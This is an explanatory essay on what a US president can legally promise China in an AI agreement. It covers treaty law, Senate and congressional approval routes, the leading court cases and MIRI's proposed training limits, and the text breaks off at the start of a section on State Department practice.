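# What a President Can Promise a Rival State on AI

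## What makes an agreement between states binding

An international agreement is a promise, or an exchange of promises, between governments. On artificial intelligence (AI), two governments might promise to keep humans in charge of certain weapons, or to limit what their companies build. The executive, meaning the head of state or government and the ministries and agencies that answer to them, normally negotiates these agreements. In the United States, the president leads the executive. Much of the interest in AI agreements therefore concerns what an American president can promise a rival, above all China. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has already announced agreements on AI with President Donald Trump.

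An agreement can be binding in two senses. It can bind one state towards another under international law, so that if the United States breaks it, China has a legal complaint against the United States as a whole. It can also bind people inside a country, so that judges apply it, officials have to follow it, and a company that ignores it risks a penalty. Whether it does depends on that country's constitution and statutes.

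An agreement can bind a state under international law without binding its companies under domestic law. Suppose a president signs a binding agreement with China to cap the size of new AI systems. The United States then has a duty to China to keep the cap, but American companies are not parties to the agreement. Unless existing domestic law lets officials enforce the cap against those companies, Congress has to pass a law that does, which lawyers call implementing legislation. The reverse can also happen. The Basel III standards on how much capital banks must hold create no legal duty between states, but American agencies used powers Congress had given them to write the standards into regulations that American banks must follow.

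### The Vienna Convention

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on agreements between states. It came into force in 1980, and the United Nations counts 119 parties to it. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whether it consists of one document or several and whatever its title.

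An agreement's title is the most common source of confusion, because a "memorandum", a "protocol" or a set of "minutes" can be a treaty. The main test is whether the agreement is "governed by international law", which excludes purely political promises and ordinary contracts that two governments place under some country's commercial law. Writing matters less than the definition suggests, since Article 3 preserves whatever legal force an unwritten agreement has.

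Article 2 also does not change what these terms mean in each country's own law. This matters in the United States, where constitutional lawyers reserve the word "treaty" for agreements that the Senate has approved by a two-thirds vote, so the same document can be a treaty under international law and a different kind of agreement under American law.

Signing a treaty does not always mean consenting to it. States may choose how they consent, and under Article 12 a signature is enough if the text provides for that or the negotiators otherwise agreed on it. Many treaties call for ratification instead. The signature then comes first, and the state takes on the full obligation later, through a formal act addressed to the other parties, usually the exchange or deposit of a document. Governments use the time in between to get whatever approval they need at home. (American newspapers often write that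 the Senate ratifies treaties. Strictly, the senators give their consent and the president ratifies.)

A state can have legal obligations between signing a treaty and ratifying it. Under Article 18, a state that has signed subject to ratification must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Under Article 25, the negotiating states can also agree to apply all or part of the treaty provisionally in the meantime. Unless they agree otherwise, a state can end that provisional application by giving notice that it will not become a party.

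Article 7 sets out who can represent a state in making a treaty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do everything needed to conclude one without proving their authority. An ambassador can adopt a text with the host government on the same basis, but needs further authority to consent to the treaty. Anyone else, including a commerce secretary or a White House adviser on AI, ordinarily needs "full powers", a document that names the person as the state's representative. The document is not needed if the states' practice or the circumstances show that they meant to do without it. If someone without authority signs, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. If a president privately tells an authorised envoy to accept inspections of government sites only, and the envoy agrees to inspections everywhere, under Article 47 the president cannot use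 that instruction to contest the envoy's consent unless the other state was notified of it beforehand.

Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 requires the parties to perform it in good faith, and under Article 27 a party may not use its domestic law to justify failing to do so. A government that fails to perform because its legislature won't pass the necessary bill is still in breach. The rule is harsh, but without it any state could escape a treaty by changing its statutes, and negotiators would need to know the other side's constitution in detail.

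Article 46 contains a narrow exception for consent that a state gave in violation of its own rules on who can make treaties. The violation must concern a rule of fundamental importance, and it must be "manifest", which means objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith. The exception would probably be hard to use, even in the seemingly clear case of a president who signs something that should have gone to the Senate. The United States makes far more international commitments outside the Senate's treaty procedure than through it, and American scholars still disagree about which subjects require which procedure. A foreign government could therefore reasonably say that it saw nothing wrong.

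The United States, however, has never joined the Convention. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*, lists an American signature on 24 April 1970 and no ratification. In his request for consent, published in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), President Richard Nixon praised the Convention as a potentially important tool for developing international law, but the Senate has never given its consent. The Soviet Union joined in 1986 and China in 1997.

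The gap matters less than it might because much of the Convention restates customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The State Department considers "many of the provisions" to be custom, in a statement that appears in the American Society of International Law's handbook, *Benchbook on International Law* (2014). NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, goes a little further, writing on its legal pages that the United States generally recognises the Convention as an authoritative restatement of custom. A government could still argue over whether a particular article is custom, since the State Department's statement doesn't cover every provision. But a dispute between Washington and Beijing about whether an AI agreement was binding would mostly depend on the same rules, applied as custom.

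### Binding a state with less than a signed treaty

Three international judgments show how little formality a binding promise can need.

The oldest case concerns Eastern Greenland. On 14 July 1919, Denmark's envoy to Norway told the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's wishes over Spitsbergen, an Arctic territory whose status the Paris Peace Conference was considering. The envoy added that Denmark wanted recognition of its sovereignty over all of Greenland and was confident that Norway would raise no difficulty. Eight days later, Ihlen replied orally that Norway "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question", and he made a short written record of the conversation. In 1931, Norway proclaimed an occupation of part of Eastern Greenland anyway.

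The Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court between the wars, ruled in 1933, by twelve votes to two, that the occupation was unlawful and invalid. Its grounds included Ihlen's reply and older treaties in which Norway had accepted Greenland as Danish. The judges were emphatic that when a foreign minister answers a foreign diplomat's request on behalf of the government, on a matter within the minister's province, the answer binds the country. They read Ihlen's reply as a promise not to contest Danish sovereignty, and so not to occupy any of the island, though not as an immediate recognition of that sovereignty. Even Dionisio Anzilotti, one of the two dissenters, agreed that an oral declaration of this kind could bind Norway. He thought that if Norwegian law required someone else's assent, it was up to Ihlen to obtain it before replying.

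Ihlen was at least answering a request, whereas France's promise in the *Nuclear Tests* case was not part of any exchange. Australia had sued France over atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and France refused to appear. French leaders made a series of public statements in 1974, while the case was pending. In June the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions once that summer's series was over. On 25 July the president told a press conference that he had made it clear that "this round of atmospheric tests would be the last". In September Australia's attorney-general told the Australian Senate that France's statements so far fell well short of a commitment. In October the French defence minister said that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975.

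The International Court of Justice (1974), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, disagreed. It held that a public declaration binds a state if the state intended to be bound by it. The declaration can be oral or written, and no other state has to accept it, reply to it or give anything in return. The judges treated the French president's public statements as acts of the French state because of his functions. They also found that France had not kept an arbitrary power to change its mind. Australia had in effect got what it wanted, so the court decided, by nine votes to six, that there was nothing left to rule on.

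Not every remark at a summit creates a legal duty. The International Court of Justice said that statements by which states limit their own freedom should be read narrowly. The French statements also gave unusually strong support for finding an obligation, because they were specific, the president and his ministers repeated them over four months, and another state was suing over exactly the conduct in question. Still, France became legally obliged to stop testing because of what its leaders said in public, even though it had never conceded that the law required it to stop.

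In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the two states disputed before the International Court of Justice whether the signed minutes of a meeting were a treaty. They had long quarrelled over islands, shoals and a sea boundary, with Saudi Arabia mediating. In December 1990 the three states' foreign ministers met in Doha and signed the minutes, which reaffirmed earlier commitments and gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution. After that, the parties could take the matter to the court, and Qatar did so in July 1991. Bahrain objected that the minutes were merely a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister stated that he had never meant to sign a legally binding agreement, and could not have done so, because Bahrain's constitution required a law before any treaty about territory could take effect.

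The judges held, by fifteen votes to one, that the Minutes were an international agreement because they listed commitments the two governments had accepted and did not merely summarise a discussion. The minister who signed them could not say afterwards that he had intended only a political understanding, and the court saw no need to inquire into his intentions. It also did not matter that Qatar had waited six months before applying to register the Minutes with the United Nations, or that it might have ignored its own constitutional procedure for treaties. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of his opinion, the lone dissenter, Judge Oda, thought that neither the Minutes nor an earlier exchange of letters allowed one state to bring the case by itself. The judgment also quotes the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty, although Qatar was not a party to the Convention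 and Bahrain joined only in 2025, which illustrates how the Convention's rules reach beyond its members.

The International Court of Justice relied on intention in its 1974 judgment but set the ministers' intentions aside in its 1994 judgment. The two are compatible if "intention" means what an outsider can find in the words and circumstances, rather than what the speaker privately had in mind. Leaders who want only a political understanding are safest if they say so in the text. Calling the document a joint statement is not enough, because the court had found no rule that prevents a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement in an earlier case, which it quoted with approval in 1994.

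All of this assumes that a court can hear the case. The International Court of Justice can do so only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, which is what Qatar and Bahrain disputed. The United States and China might never give that consent for an AI agreement. The legal duty would still exist, but the remedy would be mostly up to the other government. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other side to suspend or end it.

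### The four American forms

American practice sorts international commitments by who has approved them at home and whether they create a legal duty abroad:

- A **treaty**, in the US sense, is an international agreement that two thirds of the senators present have approved.
- A **congressional-executive agreement** is a binding agreement that both houses of Congress have authorised or approved by an ordinary law.
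- A **sole executive agreement** is a binding agreement that rests only on the president's own constitutional powers.
- A **non-binding commitment** is a promise between governments that creates political expectations but no legal duty.

A written agreement between states counts as a treaty under the Vienna Convention, whether American law classes it as a treaty, a congressional-executive agreement or a sole executive agreement. China would have the same legal claim under any of the three. The form affects how much of the American government supports the promise and what the president can do to carry it out.

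### An agreement with five clauses

Suppose the presidents of the United States and China reach the following agreement on AI. This invented agreement deliberately mixes easy promises with difficult ones.

1. The two governments open a hotline, and each must report serious AI incidents to the other.
2. In both countries a human being must make the decision before any nuclear launch or major military operation.
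3. The United States changes the export licences it requires for AI chips going to China.
4. Each government limits the next frontier models that private companies may build, a frontier model being one about as capable as the best that exist at the time.
5. Each government admits the other's inspectors to private data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies create and run these models, so that they can check that the limit is holding.

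The five clauses have the same status under international law. If the two presidents sign a text that makes signature binding and international law the governing law, each country has a legal duty to the other to carry out all five. Neither president has to prove authority to sign.

Within the United States, each clause depends on different people to carry it out. The clause on military decisions applies to officers who already take orders from the president. Government staff can run a hotline, but a serious incident may well happen inside a company, and the government can report only what it knows. Officials handle export licences under existing statutes, so that clause depends on how much discretion those statutes give them. The limit on frontier models restricts companies that took no part in the negotiations. Inspections go further, because they put a foreign government's employees on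 private property. If a company refused to let the inspectors in, the United States would be in breach towards China, but American courts would decide under American law whether the company had acted illegally.

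## Agreements that need the consent of Congress

An American company could probably turn away the inspectors in clause 5 unless Congress had passed a law requiring it to let them in. A president who wants that clause to work therefore has to involve Congress, by taking either a treaty to the Senate or a congressional-executive agreement to both houses.

### How the Senate approves a treaty

Two thirds of the senators present means 67 if all 100 turn up, and the House of Representatives has no vote. The usual steps are as follows:

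1. The two governments agree on a text, and an authorised official signs it subject to ratification.
2. The president sends the text to the Senate with the State Department's explanation of each article.
3. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings and decides whether to send the treaty to the full Senate. It has no deadline, and some treaties have waited there for decades.
4. The full Senate debates a resolution giving its consent. If opponents won't let the debate end, 60 senators can vote to end it.
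5. The senators vote on the resolution, and two thirds of those present have to support it.
6. The president ratifies the treaty, or decides not to.

When senators consent to a treaty, they can attach conditions that change how it works. In 1988, when they approved the treaty eliminating American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, they required the United States to keep to the interpretation that the president and the Senate shared at the time of the vote. To adopt a different interpretation, a president would need the Senate's consent again or a new statute. A similar condition on an AI treaty would stop a later president from deciding alone that a limit on training doesn't cover further training of a finished model.

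### How both houses approve an agreement

A congressional-executive agreement needs a majority in each house and the president's signature on the bill. A minority of senators can prolong debate on most bills, so in practice the bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. The 60-vote threshold comes from a Senate rule, which a majority of senators could change, whereas the two-thirds requirement for treaties is in the Constitution.

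Congress can give its permission before the negotiations, afterwards, or in two stages, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) explains. The CLOUD Act, for example, authorises data-sharing agreements in advance, but only with countries whose laws give strong protection to privacy and civil liberties. Other statutes require the president to submit a finished agreement to Congress. Under some, the agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it within a set time, as the current US-China agreement on civil nuclear trade did in 2015. Under others, common in trade, Congress has to pass a law approving the agreement but promises a quick vote. The trade procedure also limits debate, so 51 senators are enough to pass that law. An AI agreement could use a similar procedure, although the bill creating it would itself need 60 votes to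 end debate in the Senate.

Congress would find it harder to push a reluctant president into negotiating. The Justice Department argues that a law dictating the timing, scope or aims of negotiations can intrude on the president's powers, and one appeals court agreed in a case about a treaty to protect sea turtles. Congress still occasionally passes such laws, and presidents sometimes say they will treat them as advice.

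The Justice Department's lawyers thought a president could use the two-house route for an agreement with a military rival. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements That Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996), they called the constitutionality of agreements made this way "firmly established" and concluded that Congress could even authorise a president to rewrite an existing arms control treaty with the other parties' consent. The lawyers work for the executive, which benefits from having a choice of routes, but Congress has taken the same view in a 1961 statute, which accepts either a treaty or further legislation as the basis for militarily significant arms limits.

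### Arms control with rivals

President Nixon used both routes in 1972. That May in Moscow, he and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I. One limited missile defences, and Nixon sent it to the Senate as a treaty. The other was an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a permanent one. Nixon sent that to both houses. The House approved it by 329 votes to 7 and the Senate by 88 to 2, and it took effect in October. Congress also added a request from Senator Henry Jackson that no future treaty limit the United States to strategic forces inferior to the Soviet Union's.

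SALT I is the best precedent for taking an AI agreement with China to both houses, but similar agreements are rare. The Office of Legal Counsel cites a 1990 study that identified only three congressional-executive agreements on political and military subjects since 1970: SALT I and two on American help in keeping the peace in the Sinai peninsula.

The Senate refused consent to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Bill Clinton had signed in 1996. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, with one voting "present", so it fell short even of a simple majority. Only four Republicans supported it. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests, and that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. As a matter of policy, the United States continued the halt on test explosions that it had begun in 1992. The treaty has never come into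 force, because it requires ratification by every country on a list that includes the United States and China.

The Senate consented to New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. The treaty, which the United States and Russia had signed that April, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*, few people expected trouble, since the military leadership, American allies and virtually every former Republican secretary of state and defence endorsed it. Republican leaders campaigned against it anyway, and its supporters had to break a filibuster, an attempt to block a vote by prolonging debate. After eight days of debate, 56 Democrats, two independents and 13 Republicans voted in favour, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START*. The Washington Times (2010) reported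 that no ratified arms-control pact of this kind had received fewer "yes" votes.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The previous September, President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits informally for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a better treaty, while his officials pressed for one that covered China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. China's disarmament ambassador refused to join negotiations "at this stage" and argued that the United States and Russia should cut their larger arsenals first.

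Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes, and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In a small change, Xi's own statement did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

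Strategic nuclear weapons also had no binding treaty cap from 1977, when the SALT I interim agreement ran out, until 1994, when the next cap on long-range arsenals took effect. SALT I's successor never came into force, but for much of that time the two governments kept to limits because they had said they would. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* therefore slightly oversimplifies when it describes the expiry as the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on these weapons.

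### When a treaty becomes domestic law

The Constitution makes treaties part of the "supreme Law of the Land", alongside federal statutes. Courts can directly apply some treaties, called self-executing, but others need an implementing statute first. If Congress later passes a statute that conflicts with a treaty, even a self-executing one, American judges apply the statute, although the United States is still bound by its promise to the other country.

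The leading case on this distinction is *Medellín v. Texas*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2008. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him he could contact the Mexican consulate, although another treaty, the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, required them to. Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that American courts had to reconsider his case and those of about 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum saying state courts would comply, but Texas's highest criminal court refused.

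The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. All the justices accepted that the United States had a duty to Mexico under international law, but the majority held that this duty did not bind Texas's courts. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court of Justice's judgments, which the majority read as a promise that governments would act in future, not an instruction to judges. It also held that the president alone could not turn such a promise into domestic law, because making law is Congress's job. Congress did not pass a law to do so, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

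An AI treaty would face the same problem. If its central sentence states that each government will limit what its companies build, a court could easily read that as another promise of future action. The president then could not enforce it against a developer by memorandum, just as Bush could not enforce the consular ruling against Texas. Negotiators could try to write self-executing language, and the Senate could declare that it understood the treaty to be self-executing. But American lawyers usually hold that a treaty cannot by itself create a crime or spend public money, so a limit backed by prosecutions and a paid inspectorate would still need a statute.

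### How far a treaty can extend federal power

The Constitution limits the subjects on which Congress can legislate and leaves the rest to the states. A treaty can widen Congress's powers. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Missouri challenged a federal law protecting migratory birds, which carried out a treaty that Britain had signed on Canada's behalf. Lower courts had struck down an earlier bird law, passed without a treaty, because they thought the subject belonged to the states. The Supreme Court upheld the new law by seven votes to two. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority that if a treaty is valid, Congress can pass the laws needed to carry it out.

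The justices came close to reconsidering *Holland* in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond had spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who had become pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices ruled for Bond, but six avoided the constitutional question by holding that Congress had not clearly stated that the statute covered an ordinary local assault. The other three would have set limits on the treaty power. *Holland* therefore survives, with some doubt about its future.

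For AI, the main lesson of *Bond* is that Congress should state plainly which activities it means to cover. Congress probably doesn't need *Holland* to regulate frontier developers, because they sell across state lines and abroad, and the Constitution already lets Congress regulate that trade. *Reid v. Covert* (1957) is a more serious constraint. According to its leading opinion, no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits, so a treaty with China could not suspend free speech or the protection against unreasonable searches.

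### An AI treaty that the United States has only signed

The United States has already signed one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which commits governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union (EU). The United States helped to negotiate the convention and signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Dutch Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still lists no American ratification.

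The convention isn't in force for anyone else either. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, according to Eunews. Only the EU, which is not a member, has ratified it, in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). So the American signature has created no duty to carry out the convention. At most, the United States has the limited interim duty of a state that has signed but not ratified, which a president can end by announcing that the country won't join.

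Ratification might affect American companies less than one would expect, because the convention requires governments to address risks from private developers but lets each government choose how. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's main principles to private companies, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures".

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument by the policy writer Anton Leicht that extends beyond this treaty. He argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that treats sovereignty over AI development as a strategic imperative. This is legally wrong, because a government that ratifies a treaty is bound by it whatever its strategy. The argument is still plausible as a prediction that this administration won't ratify a treaty written largely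 by other countries. It applies less to a deal that Trump himself negotiates with Xi.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most demanding detailed proposal for such a deal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if built with present methods. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

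The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations in training runs, the computations that produce AI models. It forbids runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ceiling is low, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025. The ceiling for further training of an existing model is even lower, at 10²³.

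Limits on training are hard to check unless inspectors know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires owners to use a monitored facility for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares the cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Better algorithms could make powerful AI possible with less computing power, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, more efficient AI chips and training spread over many sites. Each country would have to create or empower an agency to enforce these research restrictions.

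An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern all this by unanimous consent. A technical body under it would track chips, monitor training runs and update the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could change key limits for up to 30 days without the council's approval. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every run in the monitored range, so an American university could need a Chinese official's permission to train a model. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving.

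Which route would each of these duties need? Either could give the United States a seat on the council and a binding duty to China. The difficulty is domestic. A related worldwide draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has each government agree "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits. After *Medellín*, a court would probably read those words as a promise to legislate. The training limits would therefore need a statute passed by both houses, even if 67 senators had already approved the treaty. (The writers of that draft say frankly that they are not well-versed in international law.)

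The chip rules need a statute for the same reason, and they may also need funding, which only Congress can appropriate. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and an owner forced to move or shut down a cluster might sue for payment.

The research restrictions are the hardest part to reconcile with American law. MIRI cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. Under that ordinary statute, some nuclear information is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in private hands. The act shows that Congress can pass such a law, but not that courts would uphold one for AI. The best-known test came in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It won a temporary order, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. A ban on publishing an algorithm would face the same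 free-speech objection under either route to approval.

A less obvious problem is that American courts might not enforce the council's updates to the limits. In 2006, a federal appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce decisions that countries had made under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, after the United States joined it. This was partly because treating those decisions as law would raise doubts about handing lawmaking power to an international body. An American agency would probably need to adopt a new limit from MIRI's council as a regulation. Congress could give an agency that power in advance, in the same statute that approved the agreement.

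### Clauses 4 and 5

Clause 4, which limits new frontier models, is a milder version of MIRI's training limits and needs the same kind of statute. The statute would have to define a frontier model, name the agency in charge and set penalties. If the Senate approved the clause as a treaty and the House then rejected the statute, the United States would have a treaty obligation to China to keep a limit that it had no general power to enforce.

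Clause 5 has a fairly close precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit private American chemical plants. The Republican-majority Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and Congress passed the implementing statute 18 months later. The government has to ask a plant's owner for consent and, if the owner refuses, get a warrant from a judge. A short-notice inspection of a suspected violation requires a criminal warrant, with probable cause. Congress could write the same safeguards for data centres.

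The Chinese government might like the precedent less, because the statute also lets the president refuse an inspection for reasons of national security, an exception the convention does not contain. Congress would be tempted to add a similar exception for data centres, which hold trade secrets and sometimes run military work. The inspectors under Clause 5 would also come from a rival government, whereas the chemical inspectors work for an international organisation.

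### Whether to seek 67 votes

Those who think 67 votes are out of reach can point to New START. It continued a kind of agreement that senators had approved before, it didn't restrict any company's main business, and most of the foreign policy establishment supported it. It still passed with only a few votes to spare. An AI treaty with China would face opposition from some of the richest companies in the world and from senators who think the United States is winning the AI race. Thirty-four senators could block it. Scher and colleagues themselves write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

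On the other hand, a deal that has to outlast several presidents needs support from both parties, and the two-thirds rule forces a president to find it. The Chinese government can also infer from a large majority, but not from a president's signature, that the opposition is unlikely to campaign on withdrawing from the agreement. If an AI agreement can't attract that much support, perhaps the Chinese government would be wise not to rely on it.

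The second argument is right that broad support is valuable, but this is only a weak reason to choose a treaty. Clauses 4 and 5 need a statute in any case, which means a majority in the House and usually 60 senators. A treaty adds a separate Senate vote with a threshold of 67. Unless one party holds 60 seats, either number requires votes from the other party, so the extra seven senators add only modest reassurance, and requiring them risks losing the whole agreement. A two-thirds vote also doesn't prevent withdrawal. George W. Bush left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 without asking the Senate. A statute limiting frontier models would still bind American companies after a president left the agreement, unless Congress repealed it or had written it to lapse on withdrawal.

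A president who wanted clauses 4 and 5 to work would therefore do better to ask both houses for one law that approves and implements the agreement. That would still be difficult, but MIRI expects that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could change the politics quickly. Senators have united behind limits agreed with a rival before, when they voted 88 to 2 for SALT I. In the meantime, MIRI suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then adding secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs. Negotiations on binding limits would come only after these steps.

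## Binding agreements a president can make alone

A president could make a legally binding agreement to set up secure channels between officials, one of the early steps MIRI suggests, without a vote in Congress. American presidents often make binding agreements this way. A draft chapter published on The ALI Adviser, the blog of a body of judges, lawyers and professors called the American Law Institute, cites State Department figures of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. An executive agreement is any binding agreement that did not go through the Senate as a treaty, so the count includes those that both houses approved. In the first 50 years under the Constitution, the government made 60 treaties and only 27 executive agreements.

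These figures overstate presidents' independence from Congress. The same chapter cites a study of agreements from 1946 to 1972, in which 88.3 per cent rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2 per cent on a treaty and 5.5 per cent on the president's powers alone. A president who signs an agreement without going back to Congress is usually relying on permission Congress has already given, sometimes decades earlier.

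### Three sources of authority

The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), part of the manual that American diplomats follow, lists three legal bases for an agreement made without the Senate's treaty procedure: an earlier treaty, a statute, and the president's own constitutional powers. An agreement can rest on more than one of them.

The Supreme Court accepted an earlier treaty as the basis for a binding agreement in the case of William Girard, an American soldier who killed a Japanese woman on a firing range in 1957. The Senate had approved a security treaty with Japan that provided for later agreements about American forces there, and under one of those the United States agreed to let a Japanese court try him. Senators knew about the later agreement when they approved the treaty, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*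 (2026) notes that the Court might have ruled differently if they hadn't. No Senate-approved treaty provides for agreements with China on AI, so this basis probably wouldn't help a president make one.

Presidents rely on statutes far more often, and some of those statutes are very broad. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Foreign Assistance Act, for example, lets the president provide military aid "on such terms and conditions as he may determine". Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor, estimated that roughly 80 per cent of American international legal commitments were agreements Congress had permitted in advance. In her draft article for the IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, a New York University seminar series, she argues that Congress gave this power away bit by bit and can hardly get it back, because a president can veto any bill that repeals a permission.

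The third basis is the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. The State Department's manual lists four of them as sources of authority for agreements: representing the nation abroad, receiving ambassadors and recognising governments, commanding the armed forces, and taking care that the laws are faithfully executed. The manual also requires a sole executive agreement to be consistent with any statute that Congress had the power to pass.

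Article II doesn't mention sole executive agreements. Their limits come from a few court cases and from practice, which goes back at least to an 1813 deal with Britain over prisoners. Judges often start from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

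### What the Supreme Court has allowed

The four leading cases all concern private claims to money, which already makes them imperfect guides to an agreement about AI.

In an exchange of letters in November 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government, and the Soviets transferred to the United States their claims to Russian property in America. Roosevelt's administration wanted the money for Americans with claims against the Soviets. Some of it was in August Belmont's bank in New York, deposited by a Russian metal company that the Soviets later nationalised. Belmont's executors refused to hand it over, and the lower courts supported them because confiscating property without compensation violated New York's public policy. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the Supreme Court ruled that the president could make the agreement without the Senate and that a state's policy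 could not override it.

In *United States v. Pink* (1942), the Supreme Court awarded the remaining assets of a Russian insurer's New York branch to the federal government by five votes to two. Louis Pink, New York's superintendent of insurance, held the assets and opposed the federal claim. The state courts had ordered him to pay the insurer's foreign creditors and give any surplus to its directors. The Supreme Court reasoned that the power to recognise a government includes the power to settle disputes that stand in the way of recognition. That reasoning offers little support for an AI agreement with China, because the United States has recognised the government in Beijing since 1979.

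*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the Iran hostage crisis. To free 52 Americans, President Jimmy Carter's administration agreed in January 1981 to end American lawsuits against Iran, cancel court orders that tied up Iranian assets, and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, said that Iran's atomic energy agency owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned power plant. The Supreme Court rejected the firm's argument that the president could not take its lawsuit away. An emergency powers statute allowed him to cancel the court orders and move the assets. The justices found no statute that authorised suspending lawsuits, but they upheld the suspension because Congress had long accepted presidents' claims settlements and the firm could still take its claim to the tribunal. They stressed that they were not recognising a general power to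 settle claims.

The fourth case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), concerned a conflict between an agreement and a state statute. In 2000 the Clinton administration agreed with Germany that a German foundation, with 10 billion marks from government and industry, would compensate victims of the Nazis. The United States promised to tell American courts that its foreign policy interests favoured leaving such claims to the foundation. California had passed a law requiring insurers in the state to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. Insurers sued the state's insurance commissioner, John Garamendi, and won by five votes to four. The majority thought California was undermining the president's policy of encouraging voluntary settlements. The agreement contained no sentence overriding state law, and the four dissenters would have required one.

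Five years later, in *Medellín*, the Supreme Court described these cases as a narrow group about settling civil claims, a practice Congress had accepted for an unusually long time. Presidents have no comparable history of using agreements to limit what American companies may build.

A lower court has also ruled against a president on trade. In 1948 the State Department and Canada agreed to keep Canadian potatoes from being sold as food in the United States, in order to support prices for American farmers. An importer sold some anyway, and the government sued. In 1953 a federal appeals court held the agreement invalid because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) cautions that this reasoning may not have been necessary to the result, since the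 administration had also ignored a procedure set by Congress. The Supreme Court later upheld the result on other grounds.

### What the State Department cites

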